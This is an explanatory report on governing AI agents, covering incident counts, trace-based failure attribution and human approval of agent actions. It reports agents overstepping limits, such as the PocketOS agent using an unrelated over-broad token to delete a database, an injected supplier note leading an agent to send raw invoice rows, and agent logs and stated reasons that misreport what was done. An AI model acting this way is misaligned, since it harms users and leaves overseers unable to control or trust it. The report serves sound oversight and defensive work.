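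| OpenAI test, July 2026 | Weak isolation from the internet | No | Stronger isolation |

None of these controls is new, and a 48-hour undo would have reduced the PocketOS disaster to a minor nuisance. This supports the case for doing ordinary access management well.

The agents probably contributed too. PocketOS could have kept its over-broad token for years without losing any data, because an employee with a login problem in a test system would be very unlikely to go through unrelated files, find a token for web domains and use it to delete a volume. NIST warns that agents may try this kind of unexpected route. Abdelwahab similarly argues that agents work faster than people and that their actions are less closely tied to what someone asked for. An agent that makes a mistake also tends to keep going, where a person might stop and ask for help. Railway has an interest in stressing the agent's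 part in the deletion, though it also changed its own software.

The model's errors are also harder to remove than the ordinary faults. PocketOS was using what Crane called the best model the industry sold, with explicit safety rules, and even a better model might occasionally misread a task. Replacing a token takes a few minutes and works whatever the model does next, though finding every such token in a large company takes far longer.

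The Meta incident is harder to prevent with access controls, because the person who changed the data's permissions was presumably authorized to do so. A rule that stops the agent from posting would help, but the engineer could still paste in the same bad answer.

### What incident counts can show

Kumar and colleagues collected 487 public records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including news reports, security advisories and court records, and merged reports of the same event. Their registry covers attacks, accidents, and weaknesses that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. It also includes some events involving physical machines. Of the 92 records with no attacker, 87 involved real harm.

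Of all the records, 38% involved real harm, but that figure depends heavily on what people choose to publish. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks and accidents in actual use, but in only 5 of the 285 research demonstrations and vulnerability reports. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations and vulnerability reports, with the same share involving harm, the overall figure would have fallen to 24% even though agents were no safer.

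The registry also shows a higher share of real harm for fully autonomous systems, but Kumar and colleagues explicitly warn against reading the difference as an effect of autonomy. Among records in which a generative AI system acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants and 8% of those about systems that needed approval to act. The difference may reflect where the records came from, because the approval group included only two records of attacks or accidents in actual use, while the fully autonomous group included 33.

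Other counts use different definitions and get different totals. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, lists 188 cases of damage without an attacker, about twice as many as the registry. Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found 695 incidents in two public databases, but they deliberately included systems with little autonomy, such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist in 2023.

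These databases are also far from complete. Wang, Zhu and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from one database and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. They then checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over, and 23 were relevant. If the rest were similar, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in these two databases alone.

A bigger problem is that many incidents never become public. A company that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. The public learned of the Amazon outage because employees talked to a newspaper, and of the Meta exposure because journalists obtained internal communications and an incident report. Crane published his own account while he was angry with his suppliers.

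Quiet failures are even less likely to appear in the public record. People notice when a database disappears, but errors like the double refund or PwC's unprofitable deals can go unnoticed for months. The record therefore probably exaggerates the share of failures that are sudden and dramatic, and it contains very little about errors that pass through several departments. The lack of well-documented cases is weak evidence that such errors are rare, particularly since few companies yet run agents across departments.

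Accounts of known incidents can also get details wrong. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary the monitor labels as AI-generated, reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention that Railway recovered the data. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" Amazon's two-person approval, but the Financial Times reported that the engineers hadn't required that approval. In February 2026, a safety director at Meta described losing control of an agent working on her email. NDTV reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Futurism reported that it nearly did.

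People can also blame AI for failures it didn't cause. A global Microsoft 365 outage and a nationwide halt to US flight departures occurred on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft traced its outage to a software defect and said AI agents had nothing to do with it. The head of the US aviation regulator said investigators had "zero evidence of anything AI-related", according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Both findings were preliminary.

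Even a complete list of incidents wouldn't be enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many tasks they complete. A hundred deleted databases would be alarming if agents had done 10,000 tasks, but much less so if they had done ten billion. To show that agents fail more often than chatbots, a researcher would need task counts for both.

Incident reports are more useful for showing how harm can happen. Wang, Zhu and colleagues sorted their cases into 12 kinds of failure and found all 12 in both low-autonomy and high-autonomy systems. In some of the high-autonomy cases, nobody could undo the action, or the harm reached people who had never used the agent. The renters who arrived to collect their cars from PocketOS's customers are an example of such people. This fits the claim that agents need more governance, though it doesn't show how often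 such harm occurs.

Incidents are a poor guide to which controls work best, because when an approval step stops a bad deletion, there is usually no incident to report. Reports also rarely record whether an agent needed approval or kept working in the background, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues could sort cases only into low and high autonomy. Public documentation also lacks detail about controls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 research papers and technical documents about agents. How agents used tools was clear in 40 of them, but where a person or rule could step in was clear in only 6, and how to recover from a wrong action in only 2.

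Companies can still use past incidents to improve their tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database while trying to fix a login. A company could test for that by recreating the PocketOS case with dummy data. It would leave a token with overly broad permissions in an unrelated file and check whether the agent uses it.

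## Can anyone reconstruct afterwards what happened?

A company that saved the right records during a run can usually tell what the agent did. It is much harder to tell why the agent did it, or which of many steps caused a bad outcome.

Investigators can fail to identify what caused a bad outcome because the record is incomplete, or because they can't find the decisive step in a complete record. Sometimes no single step was decisive, because several reasonable actions together produced the bad outcome.

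### What a trace has to contain

The table lists what the shop would need in order to explain one refund, and what it would have from a saved chatbot conversation.

| Record | In the refund case | In a saved chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message and photo | The customer's message |
| Model and instructions | The model version and the refund rules in force that day | Usually missing, so the shop has to log them separately |
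| Information retrieved | The ticket, notes and order details as they stood when the agent read them | The policy text, if the shop kept that version |
| Tool calls and results | The request to pay $40 and the payment provider's reply | None that changed anything |
| Handoffs | The summary that the intake agent sent to the refunds agent | None |
| Authority | The rule and the permission that allowed this payment | Permission to read the policy |
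| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they could see | None, because the customer decides what to do |

People can reconstruct most of what a chatbot did from a saved conversation, because it only wrote messages. If it misstated the refund policy, the mistake is in the text. But if the refund agent made a mistake in the payment system, its conversation with the customer might contain only a complaint and a polite confirmation.

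### One lamp in three logs

Suppose the shop learns that a customer received both a replacement lamp and a $40 refund, because the intake agent's summary left out the replacement. An investigator finds these entries:

| Log | Entries | Reference number |
|---|---|---|
| Support desk | Monday: lamp arrived broken. Tuesday: employee notes a replacement. Thursday, 10:02: intake agent sends its summary | Ticket 5512 |
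| Warehouse | Tuesday, 16:20: one lamp shipped | Parcel 88301 |
| Payment provider | Thursday, 10:10: $40 refunded | Payment 7730 |

Each entry looks normal, and the three systems give the same complaint different numbers. The investigator has to match the entries by name, address, amount and date, which is slow if the shop refunds many $40 lamps.

A shared transaction identifier solves this. The shop gives the complaint one number, say C-204, and every system stores it with each related action. A single search then shows the shipment and the refund in order. The shop can also search for every complaint that has both and find double refunds no customer has reported.

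Software engineers have long used this method to follow a request through many programs. But it works only if everyone uses the number. If the employee posts the lamp without entering C-204, the search shows a complaint and a refund, and nothing suggests that an entry is missing.

Even with all three entries joined, the shop doesn't know why the intake agent left out the replacement. If the tool that reads tickets returned only the latest messages, the shop would have to repair the tool. If the harness shortened the ticket to fit the model's input limit, the shop would have to change the harness. If the model received the note and didn't mention it, the shop would have to change the instructions or add a form. It can tell these cases apart only if it kept the agent's working context, the full text that the model received at each step.

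### When nobody kept the inputs

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to save what each agent received as well as what it produced, using 220 failed runs from three agent systems. An LLM that could search the full records correctly identified the agent responsible for the failure 66% of the time and the step responsible 30% of the time. Without the inputs, it did so 56% and 19% of the time. The researchers also reviewed 184 failures in an older collection that had saved only the agents' outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them.

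Running the agent again may not fill such gaps, because a replay can differ from the original run. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test environment at 24 points, restored each copy, and continued with a fixed script in place of a model. Although the copies passed a check that they were identical, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when the simulated tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time.

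The saved copies had left out only the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Restoring it removed every difference from the original run. Without it, the restored copies still agreed with each other, so an investigator who got the same result from several replays could have wrongly concluded that they matched the original.

The final score was the same in all 24 cases, so this experiment doesn't show that such differences change outcomes. A real investigation would also involve a model, which may produce different outputs from the same input. The investigator would need many replays, which would show how likely the mistake was rather than exactly how it happened.

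### Finding the step that mattered

Even a complete record can be hard to use. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, the first collection of failures for testing whether LLMs can find the cause of a failure. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems for particular questions, and engineers built the other by hand.

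They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned a failed run into a successful one. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

GPT-4o matched the experts' choice of agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once, and their choice of exact step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have found the agent about 21% of the time and the step about 12%. For runs of 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o's accuracy on the exact step was close to zero.

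The results were more useful when taken together. Across the hand-built system's failures, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A shop with 60 wrong refunds a month might learn which agent to fix first, even if it couldn't explain any particular refund.

Later methods do much better on the same collection. The highest result by late 2026 appears to be from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reached 72.3% for the agent and 52.7% for the step. Its method first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then looks for suspicious steps and traces where each problem came from and what it affected.

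In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked one of the films at step 16, and the count at step 19 was five instead of six. The method correctly traced the error to step 16 rather than step 19.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks at each important handoff whether the receiving agent used the information correctly. This distinguishes an agent that misreads a correct result from one that passes on an error it received. In four sets of failures, these checks raised accuracy in identifying the exact step at fault by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

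Newer models need less help. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked five recent commercial models to find the step that caused the failure. The models found it in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the longer ones. How the record is presented still matters. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the longer records all at once, and it found the exact step in 3% of them. The share rose to 33% when their software worked backwards from the final result and selected the relevant steps.

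The decisive error is still hard to find in longer runs. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the decisive error. Their best method identified the exact step of the error in 24.1% of runs.

Some much higher figures come from artificial failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the makers of the Who&When Pro collection planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program that found the exact step in 91% of such cases, but in only 27% of the failures that Chen's team collected from ordinary runs. The program still found 87% of the planted errors when the researchers hid the content words, so it may partly be recognising how planted errors are written.

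| Study | Failures tested | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | 184 ordinary failures | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | The same 184 | 46.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 52.7% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 ordinary failures | 27.1% |
| Zhang, Feng and colleagues | 1,140 long, ordinary failures | 24.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 planted errors | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 planted errors | 90.9% |

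An ordinary failed run often contains several mistakes. In one collection that *CatchBench* (2026) describes, 148 records contain 841 errors, an average of nearly six each. A program that lists several suspect steps may be more useful than one that names a single step. On 126 short failures, Duan's program included the right step in its top three suggestions 78% of the time.

The scores on ordinary failures measure agreement with people who read the records. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading alone cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. To show that the missing note caused the double refund, the shop would have to restore the system to its state just before the payment, add the note, change nothing else, and see whether the refunds agent still pays.

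### When no single step was decisive

Investigators using different definitions can blame different agents for the same failure. Under Zhang, Yin and colleagues' rule, the decisive error with the lamp was the intake agent's summary, because a correct summary would have prevented the refund. Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If the refunds agent was responsible for checking whether the shop had sent a replacement, they would blame that agent for not checking. Wang, Wen and colleagues look for the first deviation that led to the failure, which may come before the decisive step.

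People also disagree when they use the same definition. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Experts then reviewed the disagreements to settle on one answer.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have no single correct explanation. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs, and they disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

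They conclude that LLMs did badly on earlier tests mainly because the tests accepted only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered much of the range of expert opinion. The high scores on planted errors fit this argument, because each of those failures has a known cause. But the runs with planted errors are also much shorter, so ambiguity probably explains only part of the gap.

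In the hypothetical deal described earlier, the company lost $3,000 because it paid a commission before it knew the costs. No agent broke a rule, so an investigator looking for the earliest mistake would find none, unless they counted the commission rule itself as a mistake.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose add-on skills each pass a safety review but together break a regulation. Reviewing the skills one at a time could not have revealed the violation, and nobody recorded how the skills combined to cause it.

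Their remedy is explicit provenance, a record of how each component and each responsible party contributed to an outcome. They argue that it has to allow people to measure each contribution, trace it through verified records, and intervene while the agent is still running. They define a party's causal contribution as

κ = Pr(harm | actual run) − Pr(harm | run with that party's relevant decisions made neutral).

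In the commission case, the team responsible for the pay agent could have made it wait for the final costs. The probability of a loss would then have fallen from 1 to 0, so this team's contribution is 1. The team responsible for the procurement agent could have made it stop and question the $18,000 order, so that team's contribution is also 1. The contributions add up to 2, so they can't be used directly as shares of the blame.

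Hu and colleagues therefore scale the contributions so that they add up to 1. They count only harms that a party could reasonably have foreseen, and assign the remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap.

The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe κ directly, and suggests estimating it from traces, replays and controlled tests. The replay experiments show how difficult that could be. The estimate also depends on what counts as a neutral decision. The paper's claim that provenance is the only viable basis for making responsibility usable seems too strong, because the company could correct its commission rule without first dividing the blame between two teams. But it would still need records from all four systems to discover that the rule was losing money.

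### Audits that expect one decision

In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues that existing audit methods assume a bounded decision, in which a system receives inputs, applies a rule or model, and produces an output. For example, if a fraud check gives a payment a risk score of 0.72 and lets it through because the limit is 0.75, an auditor can examine the inputs, the score and the limit.

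When several agents handle a refund, the decisions are spread among them. One agent decides what to mention, another how to apply the rule, and a third how to correct the accounts. Each keeps its own records, often in a different format. The agent in charge may know little about how the others reached their results, and the others don't know the wider purpose of the task.

Solozobov compares four kinds of system by how many of six kinds of evidence they automatically produce: a decision's context, logic, limits, quality and timing, and any human override. Systems with fixed rules produce five of the six, combinations of rules and machine learning produce three, and machine learning with human review produces one. Systems of several LLM-based agents produce none.

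That zero means no kind of evidence is fully available without extra work, but Solozobov rates two kinds as partly available. With better tracing, four would be partly available. The logic and limits of the combined decision would still be unavailable, because they depend on the models' inner workings and emerge over many steps.

The ratings come from one researcher's analysis, not an experiment. They also exclude simpler agents with tightly limited tools, so a single refund agent might be easier to audit than the score suggests.

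Solozobov also points out that ordinary logs record effects but often leave out why an action was allowed. The payment log shows that $40 went out at 10:10, but an auditor also needs to know which rule the agent applied, what limit it had, and who gave it that authority.

### An agent's stated reasons

The shop could ask the agent to write down its reasons before each payment, but those may not be the reasons that drove the action. Solozobov warns that a model's explanation can cite rules that had no influence on its output. In the research on multi-agent failures described earlier, agents' actions often didn't match their stated reasoning.

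Experiments by Zheng and colleagues give another reason for caution. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small models that were reading failed runs. For one Qwen model, the classifier found the decisive step in 48% of the short runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair because the classifier had learned from labelled examples, but it suggests that a model's answer can leave out useful information the model has processed.

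The shop should therefore check a stated reason against evidence that the agent didn't write. If the agent writes that it checked for a replacement, the trace should contain a call to the shipping system and its result. If there is no such call, the statement is false.

Even if the call is there, the agent may have ignored the result. The shop can test this by repeating the step with a shipping record that shows a replacement. If the agent pays anyway, the check made no difference.

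### What logging costs

Full records can become very large because a model usually receives the earlier part of the run again at each step. If every step adds the same amount of text, saving each input in full takes (n + 1)/2 times as much space as saving each new piece once, where n is the number of steps. That is 3.5 times for a six-step refund and about 79 times for a 156-step run. The shop can avoid most of this duplication by storing each piece once and referring back to it.

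Someone also has to read the records. Investigating 60 wrong refunds a month would take about 27 hours at the pace of the experts who labelled Who&When, although refunds should be quicker than those tasks. Models can do some of this work, but it can require processing a lot of text. On the long failures in *LongRCA Bench*, Luo and colleagues found that a model examining the record one step at a time used about 950,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per failure, compared with about 22,000 for their own method.

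To save money, the shop could keep full traces only for large refunds and brief records of the rest. Solozobov describes a similar scheme with light, sampled and full records. But if many small refunds went wrong in the same way, the shop might not have enough detail to find out why.

Full traces also create a privacy problem. If a customer mentions recent surgery in a complaint, the trace may repeat this detail in the input to every later step, where engineers and auditors can read it. The shop can restrict access, remove personal details or delete old traces.

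It can also store a digital fingerprint of a document instead of its text. The fingerprint lets an investigator check whether a surviving copy is the one the agent read, but can't restore a deleted document.

Deciding how long to keep records is also difficult. In PwC's account of the unprofitable deals, nobody noticed a problem for nine months. If the company had deleted its traces after 90 days, it would have lost those from the first six months.

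Some records belong to other companies. The shop can save what it sent to the payment provider and what came back, but it can't see the provider's internal checks. If it hires an agent from a supplier, it may not receive the agent's instructions or working context. Solozobov notes that the shop cannot force a supplier to reveal these by improving its own tracing. When it signs the contract, the shop can ask for shared identifiers, minimum storage periods and help with investigations, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get them.

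### Records left by agents and by people

People often leave less detailed records than agents could. When an employee issues a refund, the shop may have only a name, an amount and a time. It probably doesn't know which notes the employee read or whether they noticed the replacement. The shop can ask, but after a few weeks the employee may not remember, and may have a reason to give a flattering account.

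An agent's harness can save exactly what the model received and every action it requested. Chen and colleagues recorded much of this with software that copied the messages between agents and their models, without changing the agents' code. For a single agent working inside one company, these records could make attribution easier than it is with a human clerk.

The advantage shrinks when an agent uses an employee's login, when part of the work happens at another company, or when the shop saves only the final messages. It also doesn't help much in the commission case, where complete records would show four agents correctly following a bad rule.

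## Can people supervise agents while they work?

Oversight is meant to stop a wrong refund before the customer gets the money, while a good record can explain the error only afterward. People can oversee a small number of actions this way if they see the relevant facts and have time to think, but they do it badly when an agent asks for approval hundreds of times a day.

A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review the finished work.

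| Method | What the person needs to know | In the refund case | How a problem gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | What the agent may do, what exactly it is about to do, and which earlier steps matter | Whether anyone has sent a replacement lamp | The request looks normal on its own |
| Watch and interrupt | The plan, the current step, and the signs of trouble | Whether the agent checked the order before it moved on to the payment | The action is over before anyone reacts |
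| Review finished work | The final state of each system and the steps that led there | The records in all six systems | The result looks right |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent is allowed to send files, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

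Watching an agent work helps only if there is time to stop it, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched their agents work, and instead gave them small tasks and looked at the results. One developer who did step in found that correcting the agent didn't get it back on track, and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

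A supervisor who reads only the final answer can miss a harmful step along the way. Suppose a complaint arrives in Polish and the refund agent pastes all of it, including the customer's address, into a free translation website. If the agent then refunds the right amount and sends an accurate email, the supervisor can't tell from the email that the address was leaked.

A list of the agent's steps can mislead too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant had an agent add pizza, garlic puffs and fries to an online order. The participant believed the log, which listed all three items as added, but the cart contained only two. Many of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.

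### How many reviewers does it take?

Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day and 10% of them need a person's approval. If each of those 500 requests takes two minutes to review, a reviewer with six hours a day for reviews can handle 180, so the company needs three reviewers. With only two, the backlog would grow by 140 requests a day.

If the number of requests doubles, the company needs six reviewers. If it keeps three, they have about 65 seconds for each request. At ten seconds per request, one person can review 2,160 requests a day and would finish the original 500 in less than an hour and a half.

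| Time per request | Requests per reviewer per day | Reviewers for 500 requests | Reviewers for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,160 | 1 | 1 |
| 39 seconds | 554 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 minutes | 180 | 3 | 6 |
| 10.8 minutes | 33 | about 15 | about 30 |

The company could still record that a person approved every action, and that record might satisfy a rule on human oversight. But ten seconds is barely enough to read a request, and experiments suggest that people miss a lot when they approve requests quickly.

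Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. People who saw an ordinary approval prompt took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps took 39 seconds and approved 33%. A third group, who saw the relevant steps combined into one statement, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows, took 33 seconds and approved 24%, though the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. People with more information also turned down slightly more harmless requests.

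The 10.8 minutes in the table comes from a study of finished work, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people used a coding agent for short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. The tasks in which they fixed it took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A whole programming task takes longer to check than a single payment, so 15 reviewers is too high an estimate for the refund case. Still, the study suggests that careful checking takes much more time than a glance.

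A chatbot doesn't create this kind of queue. If it gives 5,000 answers a day, about 5,000 customers each read their own. An agent's requests all go to the same few employees, who know less about each case than the customer does.

### How often people approve, interrupt or look away

Much of the available data on actual use comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval of each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is a stretch of work between two messages from the user.)

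Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That seems partly right. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

The same study looked at about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so people supervised least where mistakes are probably hardest to spot. A model classified the calls, and Anthropic couldn't see any later checks in its customers' own systems.

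Newer figures suggest that many people no longer read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these figures don't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they were clearly reading those, although they may often have wanted a different approach rather than spotted a danger.

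Smaller studies also point to fatigue. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported choosing "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

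### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make people worse at overseeing them, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more text and more requests than its user can follow, so the user begins to approve requests without reading them. Because the agent usually does well, the user also comes to trust it by default. The user gets less practice at the underlying work too, and so becomes less able to recognise mistakes.

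They add that training could make this worse. If a developer treats each approval as a sign of success, a tired user who approves a confident summary helps teach the next model to write confident summaries. The warning is reasonable, but they present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

The evidence for the rest of the argument varies a lot in strength. The sources cited for approval fatigue are a company article, a working paper, a website with no named author and a 2013 study of people supervising several drones. A test described in Anthropic's August article is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers who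 got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, which could explain part of the drop.

These testers did much worse than the volunteers in Hossain's study, who refused 45% of harmful requests even with an ordinary prompt. The most likely reason is that harmful requests were rare in Anthropic's test. Its testers met only one while busy with other work, which is much closer to a normal day than Hossain's study, where volunteers did nothing but judge requests and half of the requests were harmful.

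Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Much of the research on it that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns older decision aids, which recommend an answer and leave the action to a person. Grunde-McLaughlin's studies now provide some direct evidence about agents. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A redesigned display helped 12 participants find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

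The evidence on loss of skill is the weakest, because none of the people studied were supervising agents. The idea goes back to Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need for when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 1995 experiment on operators of automated systems, an observational study of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies, and early research on brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot.

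Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners only 17%, so a loss of skill would probably weaken oversight. One person they interviewed felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty". But people who often used agents were no worse at finding defects than people who rarely did. The study tested 36 participants on one occasion, so it can't rule out a slow decline.

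Mitchell and colleagues are therefore probably right about attention over a long session, but nobody has yet shown that supervising agents erodes people's skills over months or years. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions as they happen. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which gives the objection some support because it suggests that at least some people learn when to step in.

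### Asking only about costly or irreversible actions

The simplest remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) separates changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records, from those that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The agent could make the first kind freely and wait for approval before making the second.

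Anthropic's February study classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible. If the same share of the 5,000 daily actions in the example were irreversible, people would have to approve 40 of them, and one reviewer could spend nine minutes on each.

The refund agent is a harder case because two of its six steps, the payment and the email, are difficult to undo. If all 5,000 actions belonged to refunds, about 1,670 would need approval. At two minutes per approval, that would take more than nine reviewers. So the shop also has to consider how much money is at stake. If 5% of the roughly 830 daily refunds in this example are above $100 and only those need approval, a reviewer sees about 42 a day, each with its payment and email together. Software can enforce a daily cap to limit the damage from the smaller refunds that nobody reviews.

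The approval has to come before the agent acts. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late". The shop also has to choose what triggers the approval. Safin and Balta distinguish a fixed checkpoint, which always stops the agent at a certain step, from escalation, in which the agent stops when it judges that it needs help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is encouraging. But escalation fails when an agent is wrong and shows no doubt. The PocketOS agent didn't ask before it deleted the database, but a fixed checkpoint on deletions would have stopped it.

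Users can also write rules in advance, though this may work less well than checking each action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules the participants wrote blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because someone who approved the same request 20 times may have been tired.

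Another option is a sandbox, a closed environment where an agent can work without affecting anything outside. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission requests in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Sandboxing suits coding better than issuing refunds, because a refund has to take effect outside the sandbox.

### Keeping reviewers alert

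Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts for long jobs. They also recommend separating reviewers from anyone who benefits from a quick approval. Measuring reviewers by how many requests they clear gives them an incentive to clear requests without reading them.

Anthropic's test gives some reason to limit how many requests a person handles in a row. But even early in a session, the testers missed more than 80% of the dangerous commands. Such a limit won't help much if the requests are mostly trivial or leave out what the reviewer needs to know.

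A company can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting requests that they should refuse. Its software prevents these requests from being carried out, even if a reviewer approves them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on a similar practice in airport security, where software adds images of threats to X-rays of luggage.

If the company plants one error per 100 requests, or five a day, each of the three reviewers will see 35 planted errors over a month of 21 working days. A reviewer who catches 28 of them, or 80%, could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 64% to 90%. A month of results is therefore enough to notice a reviewer who approves everything, but not enough to rank three good ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. Reviewers might also learn to recognise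 the planted requests.

It isn't clear how long people stay careful after catching or missing an error. In Dissanayake's study, participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a single visible failure fades quickly. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out, though practice may account for some of the improvement.

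### Power to pause and undo

An interrupt button is of little use for an action that takes a second, but the company can give reviewers time to step in by delaying the action's effect. If the shop holds every refund for an hour before paying it, a reviewer can cancel a wrong one without having to watch the agent. Safin and Balta call a similar method write staging. The agent prepares a change, and the official record stays the same until somebody confirms it.

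A delay also keeps customers waiting, and an approval can go out of date during the hour. If a reviewer stops the agent after the payment but before the ledger entry, the accounts will be wrong until someone corrects them. The shop therefore needs to decide in advance where the agent can safely stop and who will deal with any unfinished work.

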